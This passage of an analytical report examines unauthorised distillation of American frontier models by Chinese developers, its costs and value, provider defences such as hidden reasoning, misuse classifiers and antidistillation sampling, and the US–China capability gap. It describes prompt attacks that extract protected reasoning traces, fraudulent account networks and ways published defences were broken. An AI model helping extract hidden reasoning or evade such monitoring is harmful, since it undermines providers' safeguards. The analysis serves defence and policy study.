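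A teacher can also grade the student's attempts, but this takes many queries. If Claude had graded every attempt in a run like R1's, at 512 per step, DeepSeek's first 150,000 exchanges would have covered fewer than 300 steps. Lambert therefore judged that DeepSeek had at most run a small experiment. The 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic later counted in two weeks of July 2026 would cover more than 23,000 steps, so volume no longer rules out large-scale grading. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it used the exchanges for grading.

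The biggest measured saving at this stage comes from on-policy distillation, where the teacher supervises the student's own attempts. Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models says this took a tenth of the compute of reinforcement learning and gave a better result. But Alibaba owned the teacher and could use its full output probabilities, which Claude's API doesn't provide. A Chinese developer can get such probabilities from another Chinese company's open-weight model.

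**Serving users.** A developer still needs chips for every answer its own model writes. Distillation reduces how many chips it needs if the resulting model is smaller and nearly as good. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer weights than GPT-5, yet people preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time. A Chinese company can get this saving in chips by distilling its own large model, without querying an American one. If it instead relays a customer's question to Claude, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing, it needs none of its own chips to write the answer, but it can do this only while its accounts stay open.

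### What sixteen million answers would cost

The table compares these savings with the price of the text, using the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026. Anthropic didn't say how long the exchanges were, so the table uses two lengths. The other assumptions are that all tokens cost $15 per million (the list price at the time for text written by Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models), that an hour on a leading chip costs $2, and that the student has 37 billion active weights, like V3.

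| | 2,000 tokens per exchange | 20,000 tokens per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Total text | 32 billion tokens | 320 billion tokens |
| Compared with V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Cost of the text | $480,000 | $4.8 million |
| Chip-hours that the same money would rent | 240,000 | 2.4 million |
| H100-hours to train the student on the text once | about 4,900 | about 49,000 |

The shorter length is probably too low for agents. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, for a total of 150 to 400 billion. But much of a long exchange may be repetition, because an agent sends the whole history of its task with each request. In a task with 50 requests that each add 1,000 tokens, the average request contains about 25,000 tokens, of which only 1,000 are new. The developer can train on the new text once, and it pays less for text the model reads than for text the model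 writes. A total of 320 billion tokens could therefore contain far less usable material and cost less than the table gives.

Even the smaller total would be a lot of post-training data, though it would hardly matter as pre-training text. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that the set DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models had around 4 billion.

The cost is also small next to a developer's budget. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute in nine months of 2025, and all sixteen million exchanges, even at the longer length, would cost about 3 percent of that. If list prices cover Anthropic's costs, generating the answers took at most 2.4 million chip-hours, and probably much less. A Chinese company that wanted only that much computation could rent it.

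### Why the saving is hard to price

A teacher's answers can save the student's developer far more computation than the teacher used to write them. Suppose a mathematics problem needs 10,000 tokens of working. A student that solves it once in 1,000 attempts has to write about 10 million tokens to find one good solution. If the teacher solves it half the time, the student's developer can get a good solution from about 20,000 tokens of the teacher's output, 500 times fewer. The teacher succeeds more often because of its long and expensive development, which included reinforcement learning and the failed experiments that came before it.

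The saving shrinks quickly as the student improves. Once the student solves the same problem in one attempt out of four, it needs 40,000 tokens to find a solution by itself, only twice as many as the teacher. *Solving Without Stopping* found that small students gained almost entirely on problems they could already solve some of the time, which suggests that the saving was closer to twofold for most of the useful answers.

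A teacher's answers are worth what the follower would otherwise have to spend to get equally good training data. It could instead use an open-weight teacher, train its own model by trial and error, collect its users' work or hire experts. The teacher's development cost would overstate the answers' value. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but sixteen million answers from one of its models don't contain $5 billion worth of research, because they cover only the tasks that somebody asked about and leave out the methods.

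*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes Western developers as distilling from people, because they pay specialists through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to solve problems and write down their reasoning. On this account, Chinese developers query models instead because that is much cheaper and the quality is nearly as good. Where this is true, distillation saves a lot of money but little compute, because hiring experts requires wages rather than chip time.

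Efficient design makes it still harder to measure how much computing power distillation saves. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a House committee in April 2026, described how Chinese companies make up for scarce chips with "mixture-of-experts" models, which activate only some of their weights for each token. Epoch AI roughly estimates that R1 used a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1. That difference could come from design, distillation, published ideas or an error in the o1 estimate, so low training compute doesn't show how much a developer copied.

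CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that a proper measurement would require training a Chinese developer's model twice under the same conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. No outside analyst has the base model, the developer's private data or the full set of answers used for distillation, and each attempt could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even Anthropic can't say precisely how much the accused companies gained; Jacob Klein, who works there, told Fox News only that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial".

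CNAS infers that distillation brings a large benefit, since capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to do it otherwise. The cost estimate weakens this inference, because a company will spend a few million dollars and accept some risk of losing its accounts for even a modest improvement in a model that costs far more to develop. The campaigns show that the answers were worth more to these companies than their low price, but they could still be worth much less than the chips the companies lack.

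### Do answers replace chips or make them worth more?

Economists call two goods substitutes if having more of one reduces the need for the other, and complements if having more of one makes the other more useful. If a model's answers are a substitute for chips, limits on chips constrain a developer less as it collects more answers, but if they are a complement, the limits still constrain it.

A small example shows how much depends on this. Suppose an American developer has 100 units of compute and a Chinese one has 10.

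- As a substitute, the answers do work that would otherwise take 20 units. The Chinese developer now performs as if it had 30. If new controls halve its chips, it falls to 25, a loss of 17 percent.
- As a complement, the answers make each chip three times as productive. The Chinese developer again performs as if it had 30, but halving its chips takes it down to 15, a loss of 50 percent.

Distillation helps the Chinese developer by the same amount in both cases, and someone who looked only at its models couldn't tell which case applied. But tighter chip controls would do three times as much damage in the second case as in the first.

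Real developers face a mixture of the two cases. Answers replace chips in making post-training data, and CNAS stresses that this frees Chinese companies' limited compute for other work. They also let a follower skip some experiments. Pre-training, reinforcement learning and serving are closer to the second case. Better starting data makes a training run more productive, but the run still needs chips, and a model that attracts more users needs more of them.

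#### Anthropic

Anthropic says that distillation undermines the chip controls but also depends on advanced chips. In *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, the company calls algorithmic improvements a "multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", because developers need experiments to find them and chips to use them. It adds that a developer needs some minimum amount of compute to distill effectively.

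The two arguments are compatible. In the second case of the example, distillation takes the Chinese developer from 10 to 30, which narrows the gap a great deal, but each chip it loses still sets it back. Anthropic's claim that chip limits would restrict the distilling itself is weaker. Sending queries takes only ordinary computers, since Anthropic's own chips generate the answers. Training on those answers is not a serious obstacle either. One pass over the larger set would take about 49,000 H100-hours, or less than three days on 760 H100s, roughly the number that a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese customers without a licence. Distillation does require some minimum amount of computing power, but only an extremely tight limit would keep a serious developer below it. Chip controls have more effect on the reinforcement learning and serving that come afterwards.

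#### Nathan Lambert

Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone". He says some Chinese companies have more money than they can spend on chips, and that getting into a banned API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of GPUs. But he doesn't consider distillation crucial to these companies' post-training, because reinforcement learning still requires them to generate attempts with their own models. He thinks limits on GPU sales would have far more effect than limits on distillation.

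He goes further in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written after Kimi K3 came out. He says distillation matters most when a model enters a new field. A developer gathers prompts, gets good answers from a frontier model and fine-tunes on them, but then has "A TON of work" left before its model is competitive. As reinforcement learning has grown, that first step has contributed a smaller share of performance.

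Published recipes support his account of the order of the training stages. According to Interconnects, Moonshot fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 and then used reinforcement learning on text and images together, while Z.ai put GLM-5 through three successive rounds of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. But the recipes don't show how much each stage contributed, so his claim that distillation is fading rests largely on his own experience of training models.

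By Anthropic's later counts, Chinese companies seem to have collected many more answers from the best American models in the summer of 2026 than before, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that those answers are becoming less useful. Lambert also says that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that the most successful open projects have had trouble switching to stronger teachers. If so, an open-weight teacher should often do just as well. One explanation is that Claude was still unusually good at long coding and agent tasks, as Lambert wrote in February. Another is that the answers are so cheap that companies collect them without knowing how much they will help.

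#### Kevin Xu

Kevin Xu, who writes Interconnected, sees distillation as a way to fix a shortage of data. If he is right, a model's answers mostly replace the work of paid experts and do little to raise or lower the need for chips. He expects cutting off distillation completely would set some independent laboratories back until Chinese data suppliers filled the gap. A data industry has low margins and few barriers to entry, and is much easier to build than an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine.

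Some evidence supports this. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* describes how Moonshot made its own training data for Kimi K2 by building simulated tools and users and keeping the attempts that a model judged successful. A company with a popular coding product can also learn from its customers, as the American company Cursor did when it trained Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 further on its users' programming sessions. But simulated environments take chips to run, so a developer that loses access to Claude and builds them instead will need more compute than before. The temporary setback Xu describes would therefore last longer for a company that is short of chips, which is a reason to think that Claude's answers do substitute for some compute.

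Xu also suggests that America might do better to let some distillation continue. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert relays the idea that Chinese companies that rely on copying will never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, while a cut-off would force them to learn. This assumes that distilling keeps companies from doing their own research, which doesn't seem to be true so far. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the accused companies, have both published original training methods. Xu also bases the idea on the claim that a student model can never be more capable than its teacher, which isn't true in general. Lambert gives the counterexample of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, largely, he believes, because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

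### How much of the gap a saving could close

According to an Epoch AI analysis, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Its author guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage severalfold but doesn't remove it. The limits calculated from the companies' accounts, between 2.6-fold and sixfold, also suggest this, although they rest on different assumptions.

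A follower that saves computing power this way must also keep up with the leaders' growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its growth at fourfold a year. At that rate, a one-off threefold saving would offset less than ten months of Anthropic's growth if the follower's own budget stayed flat. The follower can repeat the saving by distilling each new American model, but to hold its position it must also keep adding chips.

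American companies also benefit from distillation, and they benefit first, because they can train on their own best models before anyone else can query them. They can also use the full probabilities those models assign to each possible next token. Epoch AI stresses that a technique helps companies with little compute catch up only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders. Distilling a rival's model probably does help them more, since the rival has paid to develop the teacher, but comparing them with a developer that has no teacher overstates the advantage.

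### What a follower cannot copy

A developer can't collect answers from a model it can't query, so a follower that relies on distillation always starts late. Suppose an American company uses a new model internally for two months before releasing it. A Chinese developer then spends a month collecting and filtering answers and two weeks fine-tuning. Its model is ready three and a half months after the American one was. If it also needs a new three-month training run, the delay grows to six and a half months, and by then the American company may have released a successor.

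This is why Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, although the US government says it did affect K3. He expects Fable 5 could still help later models.

The delay gets longer if American companies keep their best models to themselves or give them only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. These companies can still use a withheld model to write training data and speed up their own research. Epoch AI expects this kind of help to become much more important within a few years, which would widen the gap in capability even if the gap in chips stayed the same. Anthropic complains that Chinese laboratories also use released American models as research tools, which gives them some of the same benefit without distillation.

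A developer that uses distillation can surpass the model it copied in areas where it does its own reinforcement learning or finds a better method. Catching up through distillation also leaves it more compute for new work. Once it is ahead, however, it has no better model to copy, so it has to run its own experiments, including the ones that fail. Epoch AI doubts that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute will make such discoveries faster than the leaders. Transformer-based language models and reasoning models both came from companies with a lot of compute, though DeepSeek's more efficient training methods show that developers with less compute can also produce important ideas.

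The limit is looser for developers further behind. Once one Chinese company has released an open-weight model that learned from Claude, every other developer can distill that model without a fraudulent account and can see its full output probabilities. Those developers will be another step behind the frontier, but Anthropic can no longer cut them off.

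## Can providers stop unauthorised distillation?

Providers of leading models can make distillation slower and more expensive, but none of their defences stops it completely. Their best results so far come from hiding the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported that new measures had cut the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. Changing the text of the answers has worked much less well in published tests.

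### Why one query gives so little away

A query becomes distillation only when someone trains a model on the answer. Providers can't see that training, so they have to look for patterns across many queries.

Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a distiller, and a certain style of prompt is twice as common among distillers as among other customers. One such prompt raises the chance that an account belongs to a distiller to only about 2 in 10,000. But if the account sends twenty of them, and each counts as separate evidence, the odds double twenty times, to about 100 to 1 that it belongs to a distiller.

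An honest customer's prompts are often similar to each other too. A company testing its own software, for example, may send the same questions repeatedly. On 24 November 2026 an anonymous writer on the forum Hacker News complained that Anthropic had accused their firm of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. According to KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), the writer said the firm trained no models and suspected that its automated tests had set off the alarm. The writer did not publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented two days later, so the story is unconfirmed. If it is true, the firm had a day to prove that it had not trained a model, which would be hard even with more time.

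### Checks before access

After the campaigns it disclosed in February, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. The checks mean extra paperwork for students, researchers and small companies. Toner says every AI company faces this trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping its products easy to use. Anthropic gave no figure for how much fraud the checks prevented.

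A provider can also restrict new customers more than established ones. Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts, so it first applied one of its main technical restrictions, described below, to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026. This spares most existing customers, but an honest company that signed up in September faces stricter rules than a competitor that signed up in July.

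Resellers make identity checks harder. Some customers reach a model through a cloud company or an aggregator, a service that offers many companies' models through one account. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn that aggregators automatically obscure information about their users. A provider can use its contracts with authorised resellers to make them identify their customers or enforce its bans, though this somewhat reduces those customers' privacy. It has no such contract with a transfer station, so it can only find and close the station's accounts.

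### Finding campaigns in the traffic

The three agencies advise providers to watch for subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price, new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and traffic on the scale of a large company. The first sign can flag a team sharing one person's subscription or a programmer who leaves several agents running overnight.

Monitoring how many requests each account sends won't catch a campaign spread across enough accounts. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of relaying customer requests that averaged only about 56 per account over ten days, fewer than a busy programmer might send in an afternoon. Anthropic therefore also uses software that looks for accounts acting together. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the October results.

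A campaign spread across several providers may look small to each of them. The agencies want model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see, and Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful, because a customer wrongly accused by one company could lose access to several. The companies also need to avoid blocking distillation that a provider has allowed. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of adapting a model for the life sciences.

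A provider can respond to suspected distillation by switching to a weaker model instead of banning the account. When Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for misuse, flag a request to Fable 5 as distillation, the older and less capable Opus 4.8 answers it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes how Anthropic tells the user when this happens. A customer flagged by mistake still gets a useful answer and knows why it may be worse.

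### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic confirmed in its own test that full reasoning traces teach a student more than summaries do. A student trained on Opus 4.8's full traces scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent, as 许 reports. OpenAI found the same in coding and defensive security work. But 71.8 percent is still a good score, so a developer that can get only summaries can train a useful student.

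Claude's API returns the model's reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier thinking. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now returns an error unless the block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. This check applies to new accounts on several recent models and to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On those two and some other recent models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it.

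Some honest developers have to rewrite their software because of this. Many programs shorten a long conversation to save money, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a task. Anthropic offers replacements for some of these functions. A developer can also let the API drop the affected reasoning, but Claude then works without it and may write many more tokens, which the customer pays for. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

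Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Its false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent, which 许 says is close to that of the safeguards against biological weapons. If that rate applies to each request, a service with a billion requests a day could still wrongly block up to a million.

#### How much the October figures prove

Anthropic's reported reduction of 90 to 99 percent covers only reasoning tokens. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the claim that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower than before. A distiller with a working account can still collect finished programs and solved problems. Anthropic can measure only the extraction it recognises, so a campaign it missed would make the result look better than it is. The company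 calls the evidence early.

The remaining 1 to 10 percent could still be useful. Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over two weeks in July. If all of them had contained reasoning, a 99 percent cut would leave 121,000. That is not far below DeepSeek's entire count in February and more than a hundred times the number of examples in the s1 experiment.

OpenAI published its own account, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, on 20 November. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) adds that these are averages over the company's internal tests. They measure how well the models resist attacks that OpenAI's testers thought of, and an outsider may think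 of others.

At a success rate of 0.2 percent, a million attempts would produce 2,000 reasoning traces, but only if OpenAI failed to notice the other 998,000 attempts. Hiding the reasoning and monitoring accounts therefore work better together than either does alone, because making most attempts fail also creates more suspicious traffic for the provider to detect.

O’Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them. When an agent works alone for hours, the first sign that it has stopped following instructions is often in its reasoning, and a customer who can't read it may not step in until after the agent has caused damage. A summary of the reasoning helps only if it includes that sign.

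### Changing the answers

Providers can also alter their models' answers, hoping to keep them useful to readers but make them less effective for training a student model. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine defences of this general kind in March 2026. The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both from Alibaba. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts once: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended. Jiang then applied each defence to the same answers, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the student on the result and tested that copy.

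Two formulas measure the outcome:

Distillation effectiveness = score of the student trained on defended answers / score of the student trained on undefended answers

Distillation cost = 1 − (teacher's score with the defence / teacher's score without it)

A good defence makes both numbers low. The table gives the student's scores under the strongest version of each defence. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems and HumanEval+ has 164 programming problems, both scored in percent. MT-Bench has 80 conversations, which another model marks out of 10. The last column is the average cost across the three tests.

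| Defence | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | none |
| Another model rewords every answer | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 30% of answers deliberately wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Working removed, final answer only | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 4.6% |

Only removing the working had a large effect, and only in mathematics. In the other 26 combinations of defence and test, the student kept between 93 and 103 percent of its undefended score. Jiang concludes that defences applied to the output are generally insufficient. Rewording fails because a reworded correct solution is still correct. Code was especially hard to protect, perhaps because a program contains its own working.

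The mathematics results are less convincing than they look. When Jiang removed the working, the teacher's score fell from 78.4 to 12.6 percent. Hiding the working shouldn't make a correct final answer wrong, so this step seems to have lost or damaged many answers, and the student may have done badly partly because it trained on them. Users of a commercial model that reasons privately and then answers would not see anything like that drop in accuracy.

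Alibaba reported that this student scored 75.5 percent on the full MATH benchmark before any of this training, which is higher than the 67.8 percent it scored after distillation with no defence. If the two scores are comparable, distillation had not improved the student's mathematics, so there was no gain for the defences to prevent. The programming results are better evidence, because the student does seem to have improved at programming.

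Jiang tested defences only against a developer that asks each question once and trains on every answer it receives. A more careful developer would presumably do better, and some defences may fail if the developer trains the student model further.

#### Poorer answers for suspected distillers

Giving everyone wrong answers harms the teacher far more than the student. At the 30 percent rate, it lowered the teacher's mathematics score by almost a quarter and the student's by less than 2 percent. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend a targeted version, in which providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies want providers to do this when they are highly confident that a request is malicious, and that the provider would not tell the user.

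This spares most customers and concentrates the harm on those the provider misidentifies. Unlike a company that is wrongly banned, one that receives subtly altered answers may put faulty code into its product without knowing anything is wrong.

Anthropic has already had trouble with a related secret measure. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with hidden limits on its usefulness for developing competing models, although its response to distillation was visible. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to documentation quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. The company later apologised. In a statement that Willison reproduces, it explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner. It called choosing hidden safeguards "the wrong tradeoff". Following the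 agencies' September recommendation would mean accepting much the same trade-off for distillation.

#### Antidistillation sampling

A more refined method changes how the model picks its words. In Kolter (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, the aim is text that reads normally but is bad training material. At each step, the teacher chooses the next token with a probability proportional to:

p(token)^(1/T) × exp(λ × h(token))

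Here p is the model's ordinary probability for the token, T is the temperature, and h estimates how much training on the token would increase a student's error. The provider calculates h with a small stand-in for the student. The strength of the defence is λ, and at λ = 0 the model writes as usual.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that, in the original result, the student lost about 40 percent of its accuracy while the teacher lost about 20 percent. A company that competes on accuracy could hardly accept that loss in its own model for all its customers, though it might for suspected distillers.

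Their June 2026 paper is mainly about how to test such defences. It describes an attacker by three things:

- The query budget, Q, is the total number of calls the attacker can make to the teacher.
- The data budget, D, is the number of different prompts the attacker has.
- The interface profile, P, is what the API lets a customer send and see, such as token probabilities or full reasoning.

Earlier tests mostly gave the attacker as many queries as prompts, so each prompt was sent once. But good prompts are expensive to write, while sending the same one again costs little. An attacker with more queries than prompts can collect several answers to each prompt, and one with fewer can choose the prompts that matter most. A defence that works in one of these situations might fail in the other.

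Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with 5,231 school arithmetic problems. Even when the attacker asked each question only once, the student model scored well above the original result after the attacker processed the collected text on its own computers. They conclude that claiming a defence works means little without stating what the attacker can do. They also warn that an untested defence could do harm, because a government or a court might rely on it.

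Their framework also helps compare the companies' defences. Bans and usage limits reduce Q, and hidden reasoning narrows P. Providers have little influence over D, because the attacker can write its prompts without using the API.

### Watermarks

Watermarking a model's output might reveal distillation afterwards, but it doesn't prevent it. In a common design, a secret key marks about half of the possible tokens at each position as favoured, and the model picks those slightly more often. A reader shouldn't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. If a model trained on this text learns the same preference, its own writing will contain more of them than chance would explain.

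Suppose the student picks favoured tokens 53 percent of the time. A sample of 1,000 tokens would then contain 530 of them, where chance would give 500 plus or minus about 16, which is weak evidence. In 100,000 tokens there would be 53,000, where chance would give 50,000 plus or minus about 160, which is overwhelming evidence. If the student's weights are open, the provider can generate as much text as it needs.

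Finding a watermark in a developer's model could supply some of the evidence missing from the accusations against Chinese developers. However, a developer could also pick up the watermark from Claude's answers on public web pages. Code and mathematics allow less choice of words, so the signal would probably be weakest in the subjects that distillers want most. Neither Jiang nor Libon and colleagues tested watermarks, so their results can't be used to compare watermarks with the other defences.

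### Raising the price

A defence can be worthwhile even if it sometimes fails, because distillation is attractive mainly when it is cheap. At the longer of the two exchange lengths assumed earlier, the sixteen million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February would cost about $4.8 million. If only one attempt in ten succeeded and failures cost as much as successes, the same number of useful answers would cost $48 million. If one in a hundred succeeded, they would cost $480 million, more than three times what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025. Long before costs rose that high, a developer would do better to hire experts or generate the data with its own chips.

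Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has again charged for blocked requests, provided that the safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent. Honest customers therefore sometimes pay for requests blocked by mistake. Anthropic also puts tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying. IAPS treats defences against distillation as one of several layers that raise the cost of acquiring capabilities and make export controls more effective. Defences can also help by causing delay. If a follower needs six months to collect data that used to take one month, an American company keeps its lead for longer.

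The effect on Chinese developers as a whole depends on how easily they can distil the least protected good model. Anthropic warns that distillers can move to other companies' models, so a 99 percent fall in distillation at one provider may mean a much smaller fall overall. Other providers have a reason not to block distillers, who are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. At the list price assumed earlier, $15 per million tokens, each trillion tokens would bring in $15 million, which Anthropic can afford to lose more easily than a small reseller can.

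### What no provider can reach

Once a developer has saved an answer in readable form, the provider can't take it back. The developer can train every new student model on it, even after the provider closes the account that collected it. The same applies to conversations that a reseller has stored and sold. Anthropic's newer encryption rule helps a little, because an unlinked account can't use reasoning that is still encrypted, but it doesn't protect the visible answers in the same conversation. Saved answers and conversations lose value mainly as newer models become better teachers.

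Providers cannot stop a developer from distilling an open-weight model that it runs on its own chips, because there is no account to close. Interconnects notes that Nvidia distilled its latest Nemotron models in large part from Chinese open-weight models. A Chinese developer can do the same, and as open models approach Claude and GPT in capability, it loses less when Anthropic or OpenAI blocks its access.

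## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI, and how much of its progress comes from distillation?

The chip controls have probably hindered Chinese companies more in serving users than in building good models. In 2026 their best models were between two and eight months behind the best American ones, depending on the test. Distillation has probably helped keep the gap that small, but nobody has separated its contribution from those of engineering, published research and rented chips.

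The effect of the controls is hard to measure because no one can observe how Chinese AI would have developed if China could buy any chip it wanted. No other country has China's mix of engineers, capital and industry, so researchers can't use a similar country without controls as a comparison. Comparing China before and after the October 2022 controls doesn't help much, because ChatGPT came out the next month and investment in AI then jumped everywhere. Since then, Chinese developers have become better engineers, learned from published research and collected millions of answers from American models, while the US government has tightened, loosened and again tightened its rules. Any gap between American and Chinese models is the combined result of all these changes.

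### The gap in compute

The Federal Reserve puts the US share of high-end AI compute at 74 percent and China's at 14 percent, a ratio of about five to one. CSIS counted chips instead, and projected that the United States would have 14.3 million at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, or about three to one.

CSIS's Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, but it also includes 1.9 million Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025, which looks far too high. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites reports that Huawei made 200,000 in 2024, and US officials thought it could make no more than that in 2025. With 400,000 Huawei chips instead of 1.9 million, the ratio rises to about 4.6 to one. Counting chips also overstates China's computing power, because about 40 percent of CSIS's Chinese total is slow H20-class chips.

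National totals don't show whether any one developer has enough chips to train a leading model. CSIS thought China could already match the largest American training cluster of the time, xAI's 100,000 GPUs in Memphis, if it concentrated its chips. The 36,000 B200s ByteDance arranged to use in Malaysia would come close to that on their own, since they have the arithmetic speed of about 82,000 H100s.

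American companies have kept spending more, however. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, less than a twentieth of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A Chinese developer that could match the leaders' training scale two years ago would need many times more chips to match it today.

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) reports. Saying this in public encourages Washington to keep the controls, so Liang had some reason to stay quiet if it wasn't true, although a founder may also like to have an excuse for falling behind.

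### The gap between models

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months through the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. A steady lag means Chinese models improved about as fast as American ones, despite the controls.

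Most newer estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in for comparing China with the United States, because the best open-weight models have lately been Chinese. Epoch AI found that the best open models were four months behind on the ECI, on average, from January to May 2026. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in October, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It also reports a lag of about seven months on a test in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

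*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate, using another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The longest estimate of the lag, about eight months, comes from an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests models for the US Commerce Department. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compared the length of the tasks models can complete, measured in hours of human work. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could. Because closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, this is a lag of about 4.4 months.

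| Measure | Period | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 2023 to end of 2025 | Chinese and American | 7 months on average |
| ECI | January to May 2026 | Open and closed | 4 months on average |
| Nine benchmarks in five fields | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | about 8 months |
| Length of task completed | September 2026 | Open and closed | 4.4 months |
| ECI, cybersecurity only | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | 6 to 7 months |
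| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and public closed models | 93 days |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because scores jump when new models are released. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, the next one scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in October. Comparing the Chinese model with the American model just above it gives a lag of three months, and comparing it with the one just below gives nine. A line drawn between the two American models crosses 105 in April, which gives six. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers the trend line because the other two methods under- or overestimate the lag. CAISI also fits trend lines, while Raschka looks for the first closed model that matched or beat the Chinese score, which tends to give the shortest lag.

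The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag grew to 93 days over the next 29 days simply because no better open model appeared. Something similar happened in late 2025, when Moonshot's and DeepSeek's new models of November and December scored about 145 on the ECI, no higher than an Alibaba model from July, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.

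The same gap in points can also correspond to different lags in months. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by four months, which corresponded to 8 points on the ECI. It also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Both findings can be right if the frontier jumped shortly before the measurements.

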